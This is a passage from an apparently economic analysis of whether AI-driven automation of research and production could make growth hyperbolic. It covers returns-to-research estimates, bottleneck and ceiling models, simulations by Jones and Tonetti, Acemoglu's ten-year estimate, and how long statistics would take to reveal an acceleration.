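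λ and β could also change when machines replace people. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ might rise, because a laboratory could spend extra resources on one larger, well-integrated system, whereas extra human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly. β might fall if AI could consider larger combinations of existing ideas than a person can.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's (2025) central estimates for three subfields of AI research. With ε = 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

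The example starts when AI systems have taken over all AI research, with software still improving at its recent pace. At that pace, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability halves every 4.5 months. For growth to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

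A year of progress at the old pace would then take about five weeks. The formula gives infinite software quality about two months later, so it must stop applying soon after the tenfold speed-up, if not before.

The λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In growth models, λ is usually at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and the ratio r were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

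The doublings also soon become too short for the work needed to produce them. The third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth about 16 days, while Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

On the other hand, the example's starting pace could be too slow, because it leaves out the initial jump in research effort that automation could bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers (the plausible range is 2 million to 200 million), while the leading AI companies employ thousands.

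### Efficiency and capability

Measuring research effort as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible. No number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with σ below 1. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

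Efficiency alone cannot sustain acceleration, because the remaining human tasks hold research back. If people must do a share h of tasks, research output cannot exceed h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what human researchers would produce alone. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output at most 5.9-fold. Aghion and colleagues make the same point about whole economies, where growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

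Greater capability alone also fails to make growth hyperbolic, because the supply of chips limits research effort. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 10,000 more. If AI learns to do every task but still needs as much computing power to do one researcher's work, research effort can never exceed the equivalent of 11,000 people. The chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. With effort capped, progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

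An explosion therefore requires two ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which h shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

We can infer these returns from past growth rates because steady growth requires λ × growth of R = β × growth of A. If both rates have been constant, dividing the growth rate of A by that of R gives λ/β. In this model, AI never takes over all of the research, but progress can still explode if the human share shrinks fast enough.

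Tadepalli estimates that each year the computing power needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5, while research staff grow by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

The estimate of capability relies on METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of the best systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45. But the test tasks may differ in length from researchers' actual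 work. The AI company Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 task categories, which could provide a better measure, but it publishes only the totals.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability returns did in 37%, and only the efficiency returns did in 7%. Because the ranges only span the published evidence, Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability of an explosion. The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure, since the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion.

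Even if the central estimates are right, efficiency returns of 1.07 would produce very little acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, each 1% increase in cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only 0.07%. For growth to become ten times as fast, cumulative research would have to rise about 10¹⁴-fold. Technology would probably reach some physical limit long before then, and its growth up to that limit would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

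### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio r is the number of times a technology doubles each time the research effort behind it doubles. Most estimates of r for AI software compare the growth rate of the software with that of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, finds that software in several areas of AI and computer science has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r separately for computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues estimated it for computer chess.

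For the whole economy, Trammell and Korinek use figures from Bloom and colleagues, which imply an r of about one third. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that average researcher ability fell as a larger share of the population entered research. Adjusting for this decline raises the estimate of r to three fifths. A laboratory that ran copies of its best AI model could avoid such a decline.

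| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Several software fields | – | 1–4 | Forethought |
| Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
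| Computer chips | about 5 | – | Trammell and Korinek |
| Whole economy | about 0.33 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| Whole economy, constant researcher ability | about 0.6 | – | Ekerdt and Wu |

The software estimates are mostly above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below it. Chan and colleagues explain that software research and computing power grew together, so some of the measured progress may have been possible only because developers had more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower. Most of the estimates concern the cost of training a model, although the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of running one. Counts of researchers are also imperfect. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. The estimates could also be too low, since most ignore improvements that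 developers make after a model's initial training.

Chip research has much higher returns than software research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the workforce in semiconductor research has grown only about a fifth as fast as chip performance. This calculation would overstate r if chipmakers also benefited from advances in other industries. Even with a high r, the feedback loop is slower for chips than for software, because chip improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, while better software can be used in research almost immediately.

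Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The order is plausible given the estimates in the table, but the odds are judgements based on qualitative arguments.

For the whole economy, even the higher estimate of r is well below 1. The data also don't show whether λ and β are both high or both close to zero. Trammell and Korinek point out that this matters a great deal for automation. If λ is close to zero, perhaps because experiments have to be run in sequence, millions of extra researchers would hardly speed up progress.

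### Adding production to the loop

In the wider economy, firms and laboratories have to pay for research machines out of output. Suppose machines do all the research but labour still limits production. Output per person then rises in proportion to A, and so does the number of machines available for research. As before, progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β, but λ and β are now the values for the whole economy.

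With λ = 1 and β = 3, which match the lower estimate of r, automating research does not make growth keep accelerating, but it does raise the long-run growth rate of technology. If the population grows at a rate n, technology growth rises from nλ/β to nλ/(β − λ). With population growth of 1% a year, it rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year at the lower estimate of r, and from 0.6% to 1.5% at the higher estimate. Adding many automated researchers also raises the level of technology. At the lower estimate, if research effort became ten times as large overnight, technology would eventually be about 3.2 times as advanced as it would have been without the jump.

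If σ between capital and labour in production is 1, investment adds a second multiplier. Output is proportional to AK^α when the workforce is constant. Once capital K has grown in proportion to output, it is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the idea production function in place of R gives

growth of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ/(1 − α) exceeds β. Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition and credit it to Aghion and colleagues. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the capital share α has to exceed two thirds. At the higher estimate of r, it has to exceed only 40%, slightly below the latest figure for American private business (42%). Automating research could then be enough to start hyperbolic growth without any further automation of production. But this assumes that σ is 1 in production, and it may be lower.

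When machines also do all the production work, β can slow the acceleration but no longer prevent it. A fully automated economy can keep adding machines even if technology stands still, so research effort grows exponentially, which is enough to keep improving technology however hard ideas become to find. Each improvement raises the rate at which the number of machines grows.

The equations show this directly. With output Y = AK, a constant saving rate s and no depreciation,

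growth of K = sA

growth of A = θA^(−β)K^λ

Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating shows that A^(1+β) eventually becomes proportional to K^λ. The growth rate of capital is then proportional to K^(λ/(1+β)). The exponent is positive for any β, so growth is hyperbolic, as Trammell and Korinek also find. For output, the feedback exponent is

ε = λ/(1 + β + λ)

With λ = 1 and β = 3, ε is 0.2, so each doubling of output takes about 87% as long as the one before. If output initially grew by 10% a year, it would become infinite after 50 years. If it initially grew by 3.3%, this would take about 150 years. Fully automating production and research therefore makes growth hyperbolic in this model, though the acceleration could take generations if machines reproduced slowly at first.

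Growth could still be hyperbolic even if land and natural resources are scarce. In the previous section's example, they limit the capital share to 95%, so λ/(1 − α) is 20 when λ = 1. If β = 3 and σ between research tasks is also 1, machines would have to do only about 15% of research for growth to be hyperbolic.

### A network of research sectors

A model with one kind of research has to use a single value of r, although returns to research are about 15 times as high for chips as for the whole economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead model research as a network of sectors, in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. For example, better chips allow AI developers to run more automated researchers, who can work on software, chips or anything else. This technological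 loop operates alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simplified calculation shows how the loops add up. The amount of AI research labour is the efficiency of AI software multiplied by the performance of each chip and the number of chips. Suppose machines do a fraction f of the research in each sector, human research effort stays constant, and σ between research tasks is 1. Each time AI research labour doubles, a sector's technology eventually doubles f × r times. If the resulting doublings in software efficiency, chip performance and the number of chips add up to more than one, each doubling of AI research labour leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates.

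The lowest estimate for software in the table is 0.83. Full automation of software research therefore contributes 0.83 doublings, and progress would fade if it depended on software alone. Automating 5% of chip research adds 5% of 5 doublings, or 0.25, which brings the total to 1.08, above the threshold of 1. Modest automation of chip research can therefore turn fading progress into an explosion, and automating a fifth of chip research would reach the threshold even without any software progress. Automating 5% of research in the rest of the economy adds about another 0.025, because higher output means more money for chips (this uses r = ⅓ and a capital share of one third).

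In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research, combined with 5% automation in the other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Although the 5% is a small requirement, full automation of software research is a large one. Chan and colleagues report that current systems still cannot complete some research tasks that experienced people can.

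Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks, which arise when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, do not overturn the result as long as automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's condition on capability is a similar requirement for AI research. In both models, how fast machines take over the remaining tasks matters more than whether they ever take over all of them. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

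### Faster AI progress and faster productivity growth

The 17-month example concerns the quality of AI software, which is very different from TFP. Suppose software became 370 times as efficient, which is roughly the gain in that example by the time its growth is ten times as fast. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2% of American GDP. If AI accounted for 2% of production costs and σ was 1, output would be multiplied by 370^0.02, an increase of about 13%. Spread over ten years of adoption, that would add 1.2 percentage points a year to growth. Growth would then return to its old rate, so the explosion in AI software would have raised the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate.

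The effect would be much larger if AI could do more of the economy's work. If AI accounted for 20% of production costs, the same improvement would more than triple output. Faster AI progress therefore raises productivity mainly to the extent that AI spreads to new tasks, including physical ones.

Research outside AI may also accelerate less than AI research does. An automated researcher can quickly test a change to a program and keep it if it works. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to rely more on slower and costlier feedback from the physical world. Trammell and Korinek also raise the possibility that innovation needs information from ordinary economic activity, much as current AI systems needed the text people had put on the internet. The supply of that information would grow with output, and more automated researchers could not replace it.

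The two kinds of acceleration could nevertheless occur close together. Machines that can do all the work of production are possible in principle, and faster research would bring them sooner. Trammell and Korinek therefore think that an acceleration that would fade if only research were automated could in practice become permanent. They also expect an explosion that began in AI research to give little warning in economic statistics.

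## What could keep the growth rate from rising

In the models of the last two sections, growth accelerates because machines take over nearly all the work, or take over the rest fast enough. Growth might not accelerate if people keep some necessary tasks, or if energy supplies and factories cannot expand quickly. Some of these obstacles only delay an acceleration, while others cap the growth rate or the level of output. A cap on the level of output is the weakest support for a constant-rate projection. Even if output could never exceed a hundred times its present level, it could grow by 26% a year for 20 years before reaching that limit.

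### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how slow productivity growth in some kinds of work can slow the growth of a whole economy, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose factories become more productive and nurseries do not. Nurseries still have to raise wages, or their staff would leave for better-paid jobs, so childcare becomes more expensive while manufactured goods get cheaper. If families want both, a growing share of their spending goes to childcare, and further progress in factories adds less and less to overall growth.

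Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) notes that televisions have become cheap while health care and childcare have become more expensive. Baristas in Washington, DC, earn an average of $17.47 an hour, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India, because the rest of the American economy is so productive.

Sectors that don't improve can greatly slow growth in the whole economy. Suppose spending is split equally between two halves of an economy, and productivity grows by 10% a year in one half and not at all in the other. Each half's growth is weighted by its share of spending, so total productivity grows by 5% a year at first. If the elasticity of substitution between the halves (σ) is 0.3, spending shifts toward the half that doesn't improve, and growth falls to 2% after 20 years and 0.6% after 40. Output never exceeds 2.7 times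 its starting level.

### The ceiling on output

A task model gives this limit exactly. Suppose output depends on many equally important tasks, and yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs:

Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As machines do more and more of a task, its term shrinks to zero and drops out, so the tasks that people still do determine output. Suppose machines perform a share s of tasks without limit, and L workers spread themselves evenly over the rest. Each remaining task then gets L/(1 − s) workers, and

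Y = ((1 − s) × (L/(1 − s))^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Automation can raise output to at most (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) times L, its level when people did everything. Erdil and Besiroglu derive this limit for the whole economy, and it has the same form as Tadepalli's limit on AI research.

| Share of tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
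| 75% | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 102 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 4.6 million |

When 90% of tasks are automated, output can rise tenfold even if σ is close to zero. The entire gain then comes from workers moving to the remaining tasks, each of which has ten times as many people working on it.

Jones and Tonetti get much smaller estimates because they do not move workers to other work. They take cognitive labour to be a third of American GDP and calculate that an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by only 18%. Conversable Economist reports a later calculation by Jones in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and the gain is 19%. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the same figure with σ = 0.2.

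These figures assume that the office workers stay idle. If they instead moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, with cognitive labour at a third of GDP and σ at 0.3. Once the capital stock had grown in proportion to output, GDP would be 2.7 times its original level. The 18% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the first few years, but not to the eventual effect.

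### Fast growth below the ceiling

An economy's growth rate on the way to the ceiling depends on how long it takes to get there. A hundredfold rise requires growth of 26% a year over 20 years, 9.6% over 50, and 4.7% over a century.

Much of the growth can also come late. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, output after t years is (1 − 0.01t)^(−2) times its starting level, which is the hyperbola with ε = 0.5 from the first section. Growth therefore rises from 2% a year at the start to 20% in year 90. If automation stopped there, growth would drop to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, but until then output would follow the same path as in an economy with no ceiling.

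Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The yearly gain fell from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.4, but it stayed a roughly constant fraction of the tasks not yet automated, which is the condition for steady growth described earlier.

The ceiling also assumes that machines supply unlimited work. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI did only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computers could run at most perhaps 100 million simulated workers, so chip production would have to expand greatly before the economy came near the higher ceilings in the table.

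### Simulations of weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back the total "weak links" and simulate how much they would slow an acceleration. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more of both production and research, and higher output pays for more research. They set σ at 0.3 and assume, as in the earlier examples, that λ = 1 and β = 3. They consider endings in which machines eventually take over every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

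In the scenario that continues historical patterns, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. Growth eventually explodes if automation becomes complete, but falls to about 0.5% a year if some tasks always require people. The two cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so a budget office in this economy would not need to know whether automation would ever be complete.

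In the fast scenario, all machines improve relative to people as quickly as those in the computer industry have, by 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In Jones's updated figures, from slides for a May 2026 talk, growth in this scenario reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the year for that rate.

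Jones and Tonetti regard the scenarios as two extremes and expect a mixture. That leaves a very wide range, and the fast scenario already starts at about twice the recent growth rate. The slow one is also closer to an explosion than its first 75 years suggest. Their approximate measure of the strength of the feedback is

Φ = (0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the percentage by which people improve at their tasks, and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes even without population growth. Φ is about 0.98 in the slow scenario, where x is 1.7, and about 2.1 in the fast one, where x is 4. By this formula, raising σ from 0.3 to just over 0.32 would bring Φ above 1 in the slow scenario, although growth would still take a long time to explode.

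Existing estimates of σ vary too much to settle a difference that small. Jones and Tonetti cite a mean estimate of 0.3 from a review by Gechert and colleagues (2022), an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025), and one of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021). Erdil and Besiroglu use a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a review by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020).

These estimates all measure substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. When wages rise, firms also automate some tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper bounds on substitution between tasks, and Bayesian Investor reports that a newer version of their paper uses 0.2. Other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67, according to Tadepalli. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about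 18-fold at 0.2 and 1,000-fold at 0.67.

Bayesian Investor argues that σ will matter much less once human labour no longer limits production. The blog predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have much effect. Its main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. This evidence comes largely from software, and the blog assumes that physical work will follow. The history of driverless cars is a reason to doubt that assumption. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since self-driving vehicles competed in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

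Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would have strong incentives to direct research at the bottlenecks. Those incentives are not new, so the historical rate of automation already includes their effect. Coey also suggests that firms could invest in digital workers, whose numbers would grow much faster than the human workforce. This point is harder to dismiss, because nothing comparable existed in the years that Jones and Tonetti used to calibrate their model.

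### Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu got a much smaller effect than these simulations by asking only what AI would do to existing tasks within a decade. The calculation, first circulated in 2024 and published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), relies on Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, a small productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the gain multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For AI, this means

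increase in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

In *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks and reduce their total costs by 14.4%, based mostly on studies in which it saved 27% of labour costs. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. If firms invested enough to keep capital in proportion to output, the same gain would eventually raise GDP by about 1%.

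Acemoglu considers even this figure too high because the studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many other tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success, and allowing for them reduces the estimate to less than 0.55%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about an earlier draft with a figure of 0.71%, stressed that this was a ten-year total and called 0.71 points *a year* plausible.

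Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Acemoglu's formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each can change the result tenfold. For example, if AI affected 25% of tasks and cut their costs by 28%, the gain over ten years would be 7%.

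Like the Penn Wharton projection, the formula can only give a lasting increase in the level of productivity, not in its growth rate, because it counts a fixed list of tasks and a fixed saving on each. A low estimate is therefore a forecast of slow or limited adoption, and it cannot rule out faster growth later.

The 2024 inputs also look out of date. The savings came from studies of people using ChatGPT for simple writing and AI assistants for customer service. At the pace Tadepalli reports, the length of task that the best AI systems can complete grows about sevenfold a year. Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on a two-hour programming test that Anthropic uses for hiring. AI can now probably affect far more than 4.6% of tasks, but the effect on TFP also depends on how many firms use it and how much they save. If the share of tasks and the saving had both doubled,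 the ten-year gain would be 2.6%.

### Energy, factories and experiments

Land, materials and energy cap the level of output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even without efficiency gains, these limits would allow output to rise roughly a hundredfold, which would take less than 18 years at 30% annual growth.

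Resources could set a nearer limit. Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has enough of the resources it currently uses to multiply output about thirtyfold, as growth of 3.5% a year would do in a century. The argument also applies to growth at a constant rate, which would reach the same limit later. At 30% a year, output would grow thirtyfold in 13 years, leaving far less time to find substitutes.

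The speed of building power stations, factories and other capital could cap the growth rate well before the supply of sunlight did. Erdil and Besiroglu's evidence that fast construction is possible comes from China, where output grew by around 10% a year for long periods and around 15% in exceptional years. They argue that growth of 30% a year would require only a doubling of the best rate, with AI to help. However, China could copy technology and equipment that already existed elsewhere. If the world could double its capital stock no faster than every five years, growth would settle at about 15% a year, too slow for an explosion but several times the rate in any official projection.

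Experiments cap the rate of technological progress when researchers have to run them one after another. If each trial takes a year and depends on the result of the one before, a laboratory can complete only ten in a decade, however many automated researchers it has. More researchers could still design better trials or run different lines of research in parallel. In AI research, the scarce input may be computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out of the model. Estimates of how easily additional research labour can replace that computing power range from not at all to quite easily.

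Slow research would not necessarily prevent fast growth, because an economy with fully automated production can grow just by building more machines. For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that research difficulties alone would block explosive growth. Their argument depends on already having machines that can do the work at a reasonable cost, and slow experiments could delay the invention of those machines.

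### Regulation, adoption and demand

A temporary restriction on training large AI systems would delay an acceleration in growth, while a permanent rule that people must supervise certain work would cap output. Companies might impose such supervision themselves if AI remained unreliable. If people always had to do 25% of tasks and σ was one third, output could rise at most eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu think limits this strict could plausibly block explosive growth, though they consider both numbers pessimistic. Even so, an eightfold rise is almost twice what the Social Security Trustees project over 75 years in their most optimistic case.

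Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions on AI would hold. AI would offer wealth and military advantage, so they expect control to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons but did not stop it. Better software also makes it cheaper to train a given AI system, which makes restrictions harder to enforce. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home between the 1780s and the 1840s. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out both workers and machinery. This shows how hard it is to stop a technology from reaching other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict the technology's use within its own borders, for example in hospitals or courts.

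Slow adoption delays the gains and lowers the growth rate while they arrive. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. If AI eventually doubled output, adoption over ten years would raise annual growth by about 7 percentage points, but adoption over 50 years would raise it by only 1.4. Partial automation can also leave many workers in place. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job.

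Erdil and Besiroglu accept that delays could prevent explosive growth. In their example, a ten-thousandfold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years would still mean growth of 12% a year, so a delay that prevents explosive growth might still not make a 2% projection accurate. They think even 30 to 40 years between AI's first large economic effects and full automation would be unusually slow.

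Limited demand could cap the level of output if people insisted on human therapists or teachers, or preferred to watch human chess players. The same ceiling formula applies. Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on human labour for perhaps 5 to 10% of current tasks and that σ between goods is about 0.7. Those values would let output rise more than a thousandfold. The 5 to 10% is a guess, because nobody has measured what people would pay for human services if everything else were very cheap.

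Hammond raises the broader problem of weak demand. People are the ultimate buyers of what an economy produces, and even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production could outrun consumption and leave output unused, like China's empty cities. But Hammond also accepts that total supply and demand match in the long run, and that governments and central banks can correct temporary shortfalls. If so, weak demand could interrupt an acceleration but would not permanently cap the growth rate.

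### The dispute over explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak. They examine nine objections, including most of those above, and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth once AI can do most or all human work. They still give only about even odds that it would happen this century.

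The two judgements are compatible because several small risks add up. If each of nine independent obstacles had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance of explosive growth would be 39%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the obstacles to be related, which makes explosive growth more likely than that, since AI good enough to solve an energy shortage would probably also be good at speeding up construction. They also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the farming era, and one major new bottleneck has appeared in that time, the slowdown in population growth. On that record, the chance of another appearing before growth became ten times faster would be about 40%, though they put the actual risk lower.

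Hammond objects that Erdil and Besiroglu's result depends on fragile assumptions about returns to scale. If doubling all machines less than doubles output, accumulating machines cannot sustain growth by itself. In their model, research makes up the shortfall, as in the previous section. With their estimate of 0.32 for r, growth is hyperbolic as long as doubling the machines raises output by more than 0.68 doublings. Hammond expects the return on research to fall towards zero if AI researchers multiply, and compares them to Qatar's guest workers, who are so numerous that an extra one adds little.

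The comparison is imperfect, because in a fully automated economy the additional workers' equipment would multiply too. Hammond argues more convincingly that nobody knows whether returns estimated from past research would hold so far outside past experience.

Hammond also objects that increasing returns in one business may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to develop better ways of making pizza, but customers would eventually want hamburgers, and most of what it had learned would not help. If a growing economy keeps adding products, it has to spread its researchers across more of them, so a larger research force need not raise the growth rate. This objection weakens the argument from research, but it has less force against growth through the accumulation of machines, which needs no increasing returns.

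Hammond also expects the growth rate to change. He expects AI to spread through the economy in waves, which together would produce a temporary burst of faster growth that he thinks could be "quite dramatic". He doubts only that growth could stay at 30% a year.

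## What aggregate productivity statistics can show

Official figures for output per hour would show a jump to 30% growth within a year, but they could fail to show the gradual start of hyperbolic growth for decades. Recessions, recoveries and data errors change measured productivity growth from year to year by far more than a gradual acceleration would.

### How long an acceleration stays hidden

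Suppose yearly growth fluctuates randomly around its underlying rate with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. To find out whether growth is rising, an economist could fit a straight line to n years of growth rates. The standard error of the line's slope is

1.3 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

The standard error of the estimated slope of growth is 0.14 percentage points a year over 10 years and 0.05 over 20. On the hyperbola that starts at 2% with ε = 0.5, growth at first rises by only 0.02 points a year. After 20 years, the estimated slope would be only about half its standard error. It would not reach two standard errors, a common threshold for a reliable finding, until about year 42. By then, growth would have risen to 3.4%, and productivity would be 28% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

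The wait in the first section was only twelve years for the same hyperbola, assuming that the observer knows the starting growth rate and that errors do not accumulate. Knowing the starting rate helps only a little, since comparing average growth with 2% would still take about 34 years. The second assumption matters more. If growth itself fluctuates, a bad year lowers the level of productivity in every later year, so errors in the level accumulate.

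The standard deviation of 1.3 points for yearly growth is an assumption. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's quarterly series, annualised labour productivity growth had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over the four quarters to mid-2026, which implies about 1 point for yearly growth if quarters are independent. Four quarters are too few for a good estimate, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact value. The slope would reach the threshold after 37 years with a standard deviation of 1 point, and after 51 years with 2 points.

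Sudden changes are much easier to detect. The table shows how long average growth would take to differ from a known rate of 2% by two standard errors, again assuming a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

| Change in underlying growth | Years to detect |
|---|---|
| Rises by 0.1 points and stays there | about 680 |
| Follows a hyperbola with ε = 0.5 | 34 |
| Rises by 0.5 points and stays there | 27 |
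| Follows a hyperbola with ε = 1 | 21 |
| Rises by 1 point and stays there | 7 |
| Rises by 2 points and stays there | 2 |
| Rises by 8 points and stays there | less than 1 |

The first row shows the Congressional Budget Office's adjustment for AI, which nobody could ever confirm from the growth rate alone. The last row shows an economy growing by 10% a year. One year at that rate would be six standard deviations above normal and well above the postwar American peak of 7.2%. Two such years in a row would be hard to explain by recessions or data errors.

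### Booms that look like acceleration

The Social Security Trustees measure average productivity growth from one business cycle peak to the next because output per hour rebounds after a recession. The rebound can last several years without any change in the long-run rate.

An investment boom can have the same effect, even when firms are investing in a technology that will later raise productivity. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that building data centres was raising demand and inflation (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He expected any productivity gains that might ease prices to come only later. If the extra demand keeps construction crews and chip factories busier, it can raise output per hour before AI itself makes anyone more productive.

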